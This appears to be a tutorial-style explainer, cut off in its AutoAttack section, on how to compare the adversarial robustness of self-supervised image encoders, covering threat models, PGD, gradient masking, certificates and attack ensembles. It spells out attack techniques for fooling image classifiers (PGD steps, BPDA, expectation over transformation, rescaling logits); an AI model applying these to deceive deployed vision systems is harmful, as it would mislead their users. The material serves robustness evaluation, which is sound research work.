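# Comparing the adversarial robustness of self-supervised models with attacks

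## What is being compared when one self-supervised model is called more robust than another?

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data, using a training signal that comes from the data itself. For instance, the designer hides or distorts part of an input and trains the network to match the distorted version to the original. The result is an encoder, a network that turns an input such as a photograph into a vector of numbers, called its representation. An encoder does not name the object in the photograph, so a developer who needs the name trains a small network, called a head, on top of the encoder, using labelled examples of that one task. Encoders are expensive to train and one encoder can support many tasks, so developers often build on a public one. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, warn that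 a weakness in the encoder can then spread to every application built on it.

Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model fail. Researchers attack two models with such inputs, count the failures, and call the model with fewer failures more robust. The "model" may be an encoder alone, an encoder with a simple classifier on top, or a finished system whose encoder weights have changed since pretraining. The same two encoders can rank differently depending on which of these is tested.

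### Two ways to train without labels

SimCLR is a contrastive method, meaning that it pulls together the representations of related inputs and pushes apart those of unrelated ones. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, take a batch of $N$ images and make two altered copies of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder $f$ turns each of the $2N$ copies into a representation, and a second small network, the projector, maps that representation to a shorter vector $z$. For two copies $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the loss is

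$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates near from far. The loss is small when $z_i$ lies much closer to $z_j$ than to the other $2(N-1)$ vectors in the batch. After training, Chen and colleagues throw the projector away and keep only the encoder.

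*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes DINO as self-distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network with the same architecture. The teacher receives two large crops of an image, and the student receives those and several small crops. The loss measures the difference between the student's output on one crop and the teacher's output on another. DINO does not need unrelated images to push apart. Gradient descent updates only the student's weights $\theta_s$. The teacher's weights $\theta_t$ are a moving average of the student's, $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.996 to 1 during training.

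If both networks give the same output regardless of the image, they agree perfectly but the encoder is useless. This failure is called collapse. Caron and colleagues prevent it with two operations on the teacher's output. Centering subtracts a running mean, which stops any single dimension from dominating. Sharpening concentrates the output on a few dimensions, which stops it from becoming uniform.

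DINO training therefore produces two networks, a student and a teacher. Caron and colleagues found that the teacher outperformed the student throughout training, and *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) adds that this happens only when the teacher is an average of past students rather than a periodic copy. The name "DINO" also covers more than one training method. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) describes DINOv2 as adding a second objective, in which the student must match the teacher's features at image patches missing from the student's input. The claim "DINO is more robust than SimCLR" is therefore incomplete without the version, the architecture and the exact weights.

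### From encoder to classifier

There are two standard ways to use an encoder. A linear probe is a linear head trained while the encoder's weights stay fixed. For a ResNet-50, a common image network with about 23 million weights and a representation of 2,048 numbers, a probe for ten classes adds only 20,490 trainable values. Fine-tuning continues to train the encoder's weights together with the head. Caron and colleagues caution that both procedures are sensitive to their settings, and saw accuracy vary widely between runs when they changed the learning rate. Part of a gap between two encoders may therefore come from how well the heads were trained.

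### What the attacker may do

A threat model sets out what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to, the latter because an attacker with no limits can replace the picture.

The usual limit is a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change to the input that the threat model allows. Its meaning depends on how one measures the change $\delta$:

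- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255, which Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, use throughout, lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The attacker can spend it on a few large changes or spread it over many small ones.

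Budgets in $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ are on very different scales, so a budget can't be interpreted without its norm. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 8/255 but an $\ell_2$ distance of about 12. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real attackers poorly, but they think a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

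A white-box attacker knows the model's full architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker doesn't and may be allowed only a limited number of queries. Researchers mostly evaluate in the white-box setting because it permits the strongest attacks, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains. Attacks on self-supervised models often fall between the two settings, because the encoder is public but the head trained on top of it is private.

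### True robust accuracy

With a threat model in place, robustness has an exact definition. Let $F$ be the complete classifier, encoder and head together, and let $(x,y)$ be an input and its correct label drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. True robust accuracy is

$$\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(F) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{F(x+\delta)=y\}\Big]$$

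The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because of the minimum, an input counts only if the classifier gets it right under every allowed perturbation, and the expectation averages over inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) express the same idea in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, but they use a loss instead of the indicator, so their worst case is a maximum.

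Robust accuracy can depend on whether the minimum over perturbations is taken inside or outside the average over images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) puts the minimum outside, and read literally, that formula describes an attacker who must use one perturbation for all images. For example, a classifier might get each of two images wrong under a different perturbation, but right under the other image's perturbation. Its robust accuracy would be 0% if the attacker could choose a perturbation for each image (minimum inside), but 50% if the attacker had to use the same one for both (minimum outside).

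Researchers cannot compute the inner minimum by trying every allowed perturbation. Even if pixel values are whole brightness steps, a budget of 8 steps in either direction gives up to 17 choices for each of 150,528 values. Researchers instead run an attack and report the model's accuracy under it. The attack can miss perturbations that fool the model, so the reported accuracy is never lower than the true worst-case accuracy on the same inputs.

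### One step of projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It reverses the usual roles in training: the weights stay fixed and the input changes, in the direction that makes the loss larger. Mądry and colleagues give the update for an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which in slightly fuller notation is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

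Here $x$ is the original input, $x^t$ the altered input after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_{x^t} L$ measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel's value increases. $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the gradient's sign, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step size $\alpha$. $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any point outside $x+S$ to the nearest point inside it.

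A classifier takes an image of two pixels, computes $s = 2x_1 - 3x_2$, and outputs "cat" if $s$ is positive and "dog" otherwise. The image $x = (0.50, 0.36)$ shows a dog, and the classifier labels it correctly because $s = -0.08$. The attack has a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and a step size of $\alpha = 0.02$.

1. The attacker starts from a random point inside the budget, say $(0.52, 0.35)$. The score is $-0.01$, still "dog".
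2. With the logistic loss $\log(1+e^s)$, the gradient at that point is about $(1.0, -1.5)$. Its signs are $(+1, -1)$.
3. The step leads to $(0.54, 0.33)$.
4. The first pixel is now 0.04 from its original value, so the projection moves it back to 0.53. The second is exactly 0.03 away and stays.

The result is $(0.53, 0.33)$, with a score of $+0.07$, and the classifier outputs "cat". For a linear score, this is the worst point within the budget. On a deep network, PGD may miss the worst point because the loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is encouraging, though they note that isolated higher peaks could still exist. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a version of PGD that takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image.

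### Noise is a different test

If we add random noise, uniform within the same budget, to the two-pixel image instead of attacking it, the classifier errs about 11% of the time. A test with noise would therefore usually count this image as a success, even though it is a failure under true robust accuracy.

The gap between worst-case and random perturbations grows with the number of pixels. For a linear score over all 150,528 values of a standard image, with weights of equal size $w$, the worst perturbation moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction and shifts the score by $150{,}528\,\varepsilon w$. Independent uniform noise in the same range mostly cancels out, and its effect has a standard deviation of only $224\,\varepsilon w$. The worst case is therefore 672 standard deviations out, and no feasible amount of random sampling will reach it. Carlini and colleagues give the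 example of a system that fails once in a billion trials, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

Tests with common image corruptions also measure average performance. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from 15 types of corruption, including blur, snow, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. These changes are often far larger than an adversarial budget permits, but they aren't tailored to the classifier under test. Models in either family can withstand such changes and still be vulnerable to attack. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that this can happen with random noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that a defence which attackers had already broken still made predictions steadier under everyday distortions.

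Self-supervised training often makes representations stable under random crops, colour shifts and blur. This stability is easy to confuse with adversarial robustness, but it does not carry over to worst-case perturbations. In the results collected in *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (Qi and Shah, 2022), a SimCLR encoder with a linear probe correctly classifies 91.25% of clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 0.63% under an $\ell_\infty$ attack.

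### Three objects under one name

Someone who publishes an encoder does not know which heads other people will train on it, so they have to test the encoder alone. Since an encoder has no label to get wrong, the test measures how far an allowed perturbation moves the representation, or whether it can make one input's representation resemble another's. Petrov and Kwiatkowska describe an attacker who downloads a public encoder, alters a photograph of a cat until its representation is close to that of a dog, and so misleads a private classifier without any access to it. Kowalczuk and colleagues show how much can depend on a single encoder by training separate linear heads on the same one for classification, for labelling every pixel and for estimating depth. Raw distances between representations are not a sound basis for ranking encoders, because multiplying an encoder's output by ten and dividing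 the weights of its linear head by ten makes every distance ten times larger without changing any prediction.

A developer choosing among several encoders needs to compare them on a common task. The natural object to compare is each encoder together with a fixed linear probe, trained on the same labelled data by the same procedure. Predictions can then be right or wrong, so each pair has a true robust accuracy, but it depends on how the probe was trained as well as on the encoder. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), which introduced an adversarially trained encoder named RoCL, reports results for a probe trained on clean images and for one trained on attacked images. In Qi and Shah's collection, RoCL's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is 40.27% with the probe trained on clean images and 47.69% with the one trained on attacked images, though the pretraining method is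 the same. A rival, AdvCL, moves only from 51.00% to 52.38%. The change of probe therefore shrinks AdvCL's lead over RoCL from almost 11 percentage points to under 5, although the figures come from separate papers.

A company about to release a product is concerned more narrowly with whether its own fine-tuned system will fail. The public encoder only provided the starting weights for that system. Comparing two pretraining methods at this stage means asking which one leads to the more robust system after a given fine-tuning recipe, and the answer may change with the recipe.

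Whether encoders are tested with linear probes or after fine-tuning can change which one appears more robust. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven self-supervised encoders with a supervised one, all pretrained on the ImageNet photograph collection. On CIFAR-10 with linear probes, the supervised model kept 42.8% accuracy under a one-step FGSM attack, while SwAV, a self-supervised method based on clustering, kept 19.4%. After fine-tuning, the supervised model kept 62.3% and SwAV 79.9%. FGSM is a weak attack, and the paper cautions that iterative attacks might exploit the encoders differently, so these results do not establish which system is more robust. Results from a wider set of per-image attacks also suggest that rankings depend on how the encoders are adapted. The paper ranked the models by how much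 accuracy each lost on ImageNet under these attacks. That ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with the ranking for linear probes on other datasets, but only 0.12 with the ranking after fine-tuning, which for eight models is hardly distinguishable from no relation.

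## What can an attack's result show about which of two models is more robust?

A successful attack is much better evidence than a failed one. It produces an altered image, and anyone can check that the change is within the budget and that the model gets the image wrong. A failed attack leaves nothing to check, and it may have failed because no harmful perturbation exists or because it missed one. Carlini and colleagues call adversarial robustness a "negative goal" because a defence works only if no attack can get past it, and nobody can run every attack.

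### An upper bound for each model

Suppose we attack a classifier on 1,000 test images. It gets 100 wrong before any attack, and the attack finds perturbations that fool it on 450 more. It still gets the other 450 right, so its accuracy under attack, $U$, is 45%. Its true robust accuracy, $R$, is the share of the 1,000 images that it gets right under every allowed perturbation. The attack may have missed perturbations that would fool the classifier on some or all of the last 450, so we know only that $R \le U$. A stronger attack fools the classifier on more images and, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains, gives a tighter bound.

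The gap between the two is the overestimate, $g = U - R$, which is never negative. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define the same gap in terms of risk, meaning expected loss. Writing $m_\theta$ for the model, $N_\epsilon(x)$ for the allowed inputs near $x$, and $a$ for an attack that returns one of those inputs, the true and the surrogate adversarial risk are

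$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{x'\in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell(m_\theta(x'),y)\Big], \qquad \hat{L}(\theta,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(m_\theta(a(\theta,x,y)),y)\big]$$

Uesato and colleagues call the difference $L - \hat{L}$ the model's obscurity to the attack. If the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then $L = 1-R$ and $\hat{L} = 1-U$, so obscurity equals the overestimate, $U - R$.

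They also contrast this with ordinary testing, where the loss on held-out images is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, so adding images makes it more accurate. The surrogate risk is biased downwards, and only a stronger attack, not more images, reduces the bias. Researchers usually can't compute $g$, but a second attack can give a lower bound on it. If the score falls from 45% under the first attack to 30% under the second, the first score overestimated robustness by at least 15 percentage points.

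### From one model to two

For models A and B, $R_A = U_A - g_A$ and $R_B = U_B - g_B$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$R_A - R_B = (U_A - U_B) - (g_A - g_B)$$

If A has the higher score, it really is more robust exactly when $g_A - g_B$ is smaller than $U_A - U_B$.

Suppose model A scores 45% under an attack and model B scores 38%. Both scores are upper bounds, so A's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 45%, and B's anywhere from 0 to 38%. A better attack might lower A to 30% and B to 37%, reversing the measured order. If those are the true values, the first attack overestimated A by 15 points and B by 1 point, and the identity gives $7 - 14 = -7$, so B is ahead by 7 points. But 30% and 37% are also upper bounds, and a third attack might lower only B, to 20%, which would restore the original order.

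Overestimating A's robustness matters more than overestimating B's, because only the first can make A appear to lead when it does not. A weak attack on B makes A's lead look smaller than it is. Since $g_B$ cannot be negative, A's lead is real whenever $g_A$ is below 7 points. A researcher with limited computing time should therefore use most of it to attack the model that appears more robust.

The same reasoning applies to the linear-probe comparison by Çağatan and colleagues, in which the supervised model led SwAV by 23.4 points under FGSM. The supervised model is actually more robust only if FGSM overestimated its robustness by less than 23.4 points more than it overestimated SwAV's.

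### Two reversals

Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, report a case in which the order of two models flips even though both face the same attack. They tested classifiers for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Two of these were adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked images, one with $\ell_\infty$ attacks and the other with $\ell_2$ attacks. The table shows their accuracy on 500 test images under an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.0.

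| Attack | $\ell_\infty$-trained model | $\ell_2$-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| PGD from one starting point | 81.2% | 69.8% |
| PGD from 10,000 starting points | 53.6% | 67.2% |
| Linear-region attack | 3.2% | 68.0% |

Their own attack, the linear-region attack, applies to networks built from pieces such as the ReLU, a unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible images into a huge number of regions and is exactly linear within each. Finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label is hard in general, but within one region it is a convex problem that a computer can solve efficiently. The attack solves it in one region, samples a point near the best solution so far, solves the problem in that point's region, and keeps any improvement. Because it does not follow the gradient of the loss, it can succeed where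 PGD gets stuck.

The $\ell_\infty$-trained model leads by 11.4 points under PGD from one starting point, but falls behind the other model when PGD uses more starting points. The linear-region attack almost eliminates its apparent robustness. Results from the three attacks differ by 78 points on the $\ell_\infty$-trained model and by less than 3 on the other, so identical settings did not overestimate the two models' robustness by similar amounts.

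PGD gave the lowest score for the $\ell_2$-trained model, so neither method was best on both models. Carlini and colleagues advise against looking for one universally strongest attack, and recommend counting an image as a failure if any attack in the set fools the model. Each success proves that the model can be fooled on that image, so the combined score is still a valid upper bound, and it is at least as tight as the best single attack's. It also allows a comparison when model A does better against one attack and model B against another. They add that one defence "can be selected as being stronger" on this basis. That is a sensible way to choose, but it doesn't prove which model is more robust, because the combined scores are still upper bounds.

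Uesato and colleagues describe a larger reversal on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. PixelDefend uses a generative model to shift each image towards the kind seen in training before classifying it. It kept 75% accuracy against FGSM images made for the undefended classifier, while an adversarially trained network kept 47% against PGD. On these scores, PixelDefend leads by 28 points.

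Gradients vanish as they pass back through PixelDefend's long clean-up procedure, so PGD works poorly against it. Uesato and colleagues instead used SPSA, an attack that estimates which direction to move in by comparing the model's outputs at pairs of slightly shifted images. PixelDefend's accuracy fell to about 10%, so the original figure was at least 65 points too high. The adversarially trained network scored 51% under SPSA, higher than under PGD, and PGD failed while SPSA succeeded on only 0.2% of images. This suggests that PGD overestimated that network's robustness only slightly, though Uesato and colleagues call the evidence "far from conclusive".

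### What would prove an order

The missing piece is a lower bound. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer on a given image. If certificates cover a share $L_A$ of the test images, all correctly classified, then A's true robust accuracy is at least $L_A$. The order is proven if that share exceeds B's accuracy under attack:

$$R_A \ge L_A > U_B \ge R_B$$

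In the running example, certificates for 40% of the images would prove that A is more robust than B, whose score is 38%. Both figures must refer to the same images, norm and budget. Far fewer certificates can be enough when attacks have already broken B. Certificates for 11% of the images would prove that the adversarially trained network is more robust than PixelDefend. But certificates are hard to obtain for many networks, and Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that the robustness the best methods could prove was far below the estimated robustness of the best methods without proofs.

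Two upper bounds alone can never show which model is more robust. If both scores, $U_A$ and $U_B$, are above zero, they are compatible with $R_A = 0$ and $R_B = U_B$, and equally with $R_A = U_A$ and $R_B = 0$. Even if A scores 90% and B scores 5%, B could be the more robust model. That is very unlikely if many well-designed attacks have failed on A, but this judgment rests on what we know about the attacks, not on the two scores.

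An accuracy of 0% under attack cannot be an overestimate. Two models that both score 0% are therefore equally robust at that budget and at every larger one, since a larger budget still permits all the smaller perturbations. They may differ greatly at smaller budgets. In the MNIST experiments, the ordinary model and the $\ell_\infty$-trained one both have zero accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3.0, but at 1.0 the strongest attacks left the ordinary model with 47.2% and the $\ell_\infty$-trained one with 73.6%.

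Scores near zero are common for models without adversarial training, including most public self-supervised encoders. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared a large pool of image models under its own test protocol and under AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks. The average robustness score was 0.20 under its own protocol and 0.04 under AutoAttack, and the two rankings correlated at 0.64. The paper concludes that AutoAttack does not suit its benchmark, because nearly all models score close to zero and the few adversarially trained ones dominate the overall ranking. Using a smaller perturbation budget is better than using a weaker attack. Both spread the scores out again, but a weaker attack does so by overestimating robustness more, possibly by different amounts for different models.

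### The case for relative comparison

Many researchers accept that their scores are too high but still trust the ranking. One argument is that the overestimates are similar and cancel out, just as a scale that reads 2 kg too high still shows which of two parcels is heavier. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) makes this argument. To save computing time, it left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, cut the steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images. Its accuracies were about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses the full AutoAttack. The paper states that this difference does not affect direct comparisons between its models.

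That is reasonable for gaps of several points, but for gaps under one point, a reader would need to know how much the 0.5% varies from model to model. The leaderboard check also measures only how much shortening AutoAttack weakened it, not how far the full AutoAttack's results are from the models' true robustness.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the assumption. They ran a large pool of attacks on 30 adversarially trained classifiers and recorded, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any attack found. These minimums give a curve of accuracy against perturbation budget, which they call the attack frontier. They scored AutoAttack by how close its curve came to the frontier, with 100% meaning the two coincide. AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.9% on every model for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, and from 93.7% to almost 100%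 for $\ell_2$ perturbations.

It is therefore reasonable to assume similar overestimates for AutoAttack on adversarially trained models in $\ell_\infty$, but less so in $\ell_2$. These percentages summarise whole curves, so they can't be converted into points of accuracy at one budget. The frontier is also only the best result from known attacks, so it would not reveal a weakness they all miss. The results also provide little evidence about encoders without adversarial training.

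The assumption is weakest when the two scores come from different papers. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) used a similar measure of closeness to the best known attacks. On CIFAR-10, one library's version of the APGD attack scored 90.9% and another's scored 26%. A paper that reports "accuracy under APGD" could have used either. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) ranks models only when they share the task, norm, budget, attack settings, test images and scoring rule, and even then treats the ranking as a reference order, not as the truth. The MNIST reversal justifies this caution, since those models shared all six.

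The other argument for relative comparison is that if real attackers will run the same attack as the test, or a weaker one, then accuracy under that attack is enough to compare the models, and their true robust accuracy doesn't matter. This argument can be sound when something limits the attacker. For example, a company that lets each user submit only a few hundred images could reasonably rank two systems by an attack that stays within that limit.

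A threat model can limit an attacker's access, but not their choice of method. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many realistic attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000, and they advise planning for an "infinitely thorough" adversary. An attacker may even be able to use more compute on each image than the researcher can. Croce and colleagues needed 150 hours on a single GPU to run their attack on 500 CIFAR-10 images, or 18 minutes per image. The researcher has to repeat the attack for every image and every model, while an attacker may need only one image to succeed. When the encoder is public, the attacker can also run much of the attack offline, where no query limit applies.

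The table below applies this reasoning to models A and B, which score 45% and 38% under the same attack unless otherwise noted in the row. The claims apply only to the tested images, and extending them to new images requires allowing for sampling error.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| B's true robust accuracy is at most 38%. | Proven | The model fails on the other 62% of images, and anyone can check those failures. |
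| A keeps more accuracy than B under this attack, with these settings. | Proven | This is the measurement itself. |
| A is more robust than B, and certificates cover 40% of the images for A. | Proven | A's lower bound exceeds B's upper bound. |
| Both models score 0%, so they are equally robust at this budget. | Proven | A score of zero leaves no room for an overestimate. |
| A is more robust than B, and varied attacks designed to break A have not closed the gap. | Supported | A's overestimate is probably below 7 points, but a better attack could still reverse the order. |
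| A will hold up better than B against real attackers whose access is limited. | Supported if the test gave the attack at least as much access and effort | Accuracy under attack then measures the relevant outcome directly. |
| A is more robust than B, on the evidence of one standard attack. | Unsupported | The attack may have missed more failures in A than in B. |
| A is at least 45% robust. | Unsupported | 45% is an upper bound. |
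| A is 7 points more robust than B. | Unsupported | This would require equal overestimates. |
| Both models score 0%, so they are equally robust at smaller budgets. | Unsupported | Accuracy can differ widely before it reaches zero. |

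## How do you know that the attack is equally strong on both models?

As the MNIST reversal showed, the same attack with the same settings can be far weaker on one model than on another. PGD follows gradients, and two models can be equally easy to fool even though only one has gradients that lead to harmful perturbations. Researchers can't directly measure the difference in attack strength, but they can learn how attacks fail, check both models for those failures, and use several attacks that fail for different reasons.

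### How PGD fails on one model and not another

The simplest cause is too few steps. The earlier two-pixel classifier has the score $s = 2x_1 - 3x_2$, which is $-0.08$ for the image of the dog, and the budget is still 0.03. Suppose PGD starts from the image itself and takes ten steps of size 0.001. Each step raises the score by 0.005, so the final score is $-0.03$ and the classifier still outputs "dog". A second classifier, whose score is always 0.04 higher, starts at $-0.04$ and switches to "cat" after nine steps. Only the first classifier looks robust on this image, but seven more steps would have fooled it too, still well within the budget.

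Running PGD for more steps doesn't always help if the step size is wrong. Steps that are too large can carry it back and forth across a peak in the loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a version of PGD for 1,000 steps at seven different step sizes on adversarially trained networks. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below the best value they reached by other means. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

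Some models process the image before classifying it, and that processing may have no useful gradient. If it rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value as it was. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, although a slightly larger change can still cross a rounding threshold and fool the classifier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real processing step $g$ when computing the model's output, but replaces it with a similar differentiable function when computing the gradient. If $g(x) \approx x$, the replacement can be the identity function, which gives

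$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

This gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues also tried using the replacement when computing the output, and found that this made the attack many times weaker on one defence and useless on another.

Randomness causes a different problem. If a model resizes or shifts its input at random, the gradient changes each time, and a step that works against one random draw may fail against the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over $n$ draws $r_1,\dots,r_n$ of the model's randomness:

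$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[f(x;r)] \approx \frac{\nabla_x f(x;r_1)+\cdots+\nabla_x f(x;r_n)}{n}$$

A model exhibits gradient masking when its gradients are useless to an attack but it still has adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues call masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from a defence's design. Masking can also arise by accident. Carlini and colleagues warn that a weak form of adversarial training can cause it, so a researcher comparing two encoders should check for it even if neither has a deliberate defence.

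### Why the scale of a probe's outputs matters

Gradients can also vanish in a perfectly ordinary linear probe. The probe outputs one number $z_i$ for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$ for the correct class $y$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x,y) = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

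When the probe is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the terms shrink towards zero.

Suppose encoder A has a two-class probe with logits of 5 and 0 on some image. Encoder B is identical except that its representations are multiplied by 30. If both probes have the same weights and no bias terms, B's logits on that image are 150 and 0. The two classifiers agree on every possible image, so their true robust accuracy is the same.

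- For A, the gradient contains the factor $1 - p_y = 1/(1+e^5) \approx 0.0067$. This is small, but PGD for an $\ell_\infty$ budget uses only the gradient's sign and takes a full step anyway.
- For B, the same factor is about $7\times10^{-66}$. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The sign of zero is zero, and PGD stays where it started.

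PGD may therefore fool A while making B look perfectly robust. Real encoders can differ this way because their representations can have very different typical lengths. The usual penalty on large weights does not prevent this, because a probe can produce large logits from small weights when the representations are long.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 network. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more successful without changing any prediction. The same test takes little compute for a pair of probes. If accuracy under attack falls after the researcher divides the logits by 10 or 100, the earlier score was an overestimate.

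### How earlier defences fell

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the other two used adversarial training instead. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, leaving five with at most 5% accuracy.

Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular model. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although the designers of almost all of them had tried adaptive attacks. For most,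 accuracy fell to that of a baseline model.

A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one. Another was to choose a loss that was a poor measure of the attack's success, so that even the image with the highest loss could be one the model classifies correctly. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried. But no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

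Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and many of these contained components that are hard to attack with plain gradient descent. A self-supervised encoder with a linear probe has fewer such components. The failure rate of thirteen out of thirteen therefore doesn't apply to models in general. Still, it is a good reason not to take a designer's own score as a close estimate of robustness, especially when comparing that model with someone else's.

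### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that researchers could test a model without tuning the attack to it. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as a failure if any of them fools the model. Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size:

1. APGD starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$. It has a fixed number of steps and a series of checkpoints that come closer together towards the end. With 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
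2. At each step it first computes the ordinary PGD update $z^{(k+1)}$. It then combines this with its previous movement, using $\alpha = 0.75$ and projecting the result back into the budget:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(k)} + \alpha(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + (1-\alpha)(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\big)$$

3. It keeps a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss. It also halves the step size if it did not do so at the last checkpoint and the highest loss has not improved since.
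5. After halving, it continues from the best point on record.

The large early steps explore the whole budget, and the smaller later ones refine the best point. The first version, APGD-CE, maximises cross-entropy in a single run. The second, APGD-DLR, maximises the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest logit. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is $-2/4 = -0.5$. If we multiply all three logits by 30, the loss is $-60/120 = -0.5$. The loss therefore does not depend on the scale of the logits, so encoders A and B would receive the same attack.

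AutoAttack actually uses a targeted form of this loss, which pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

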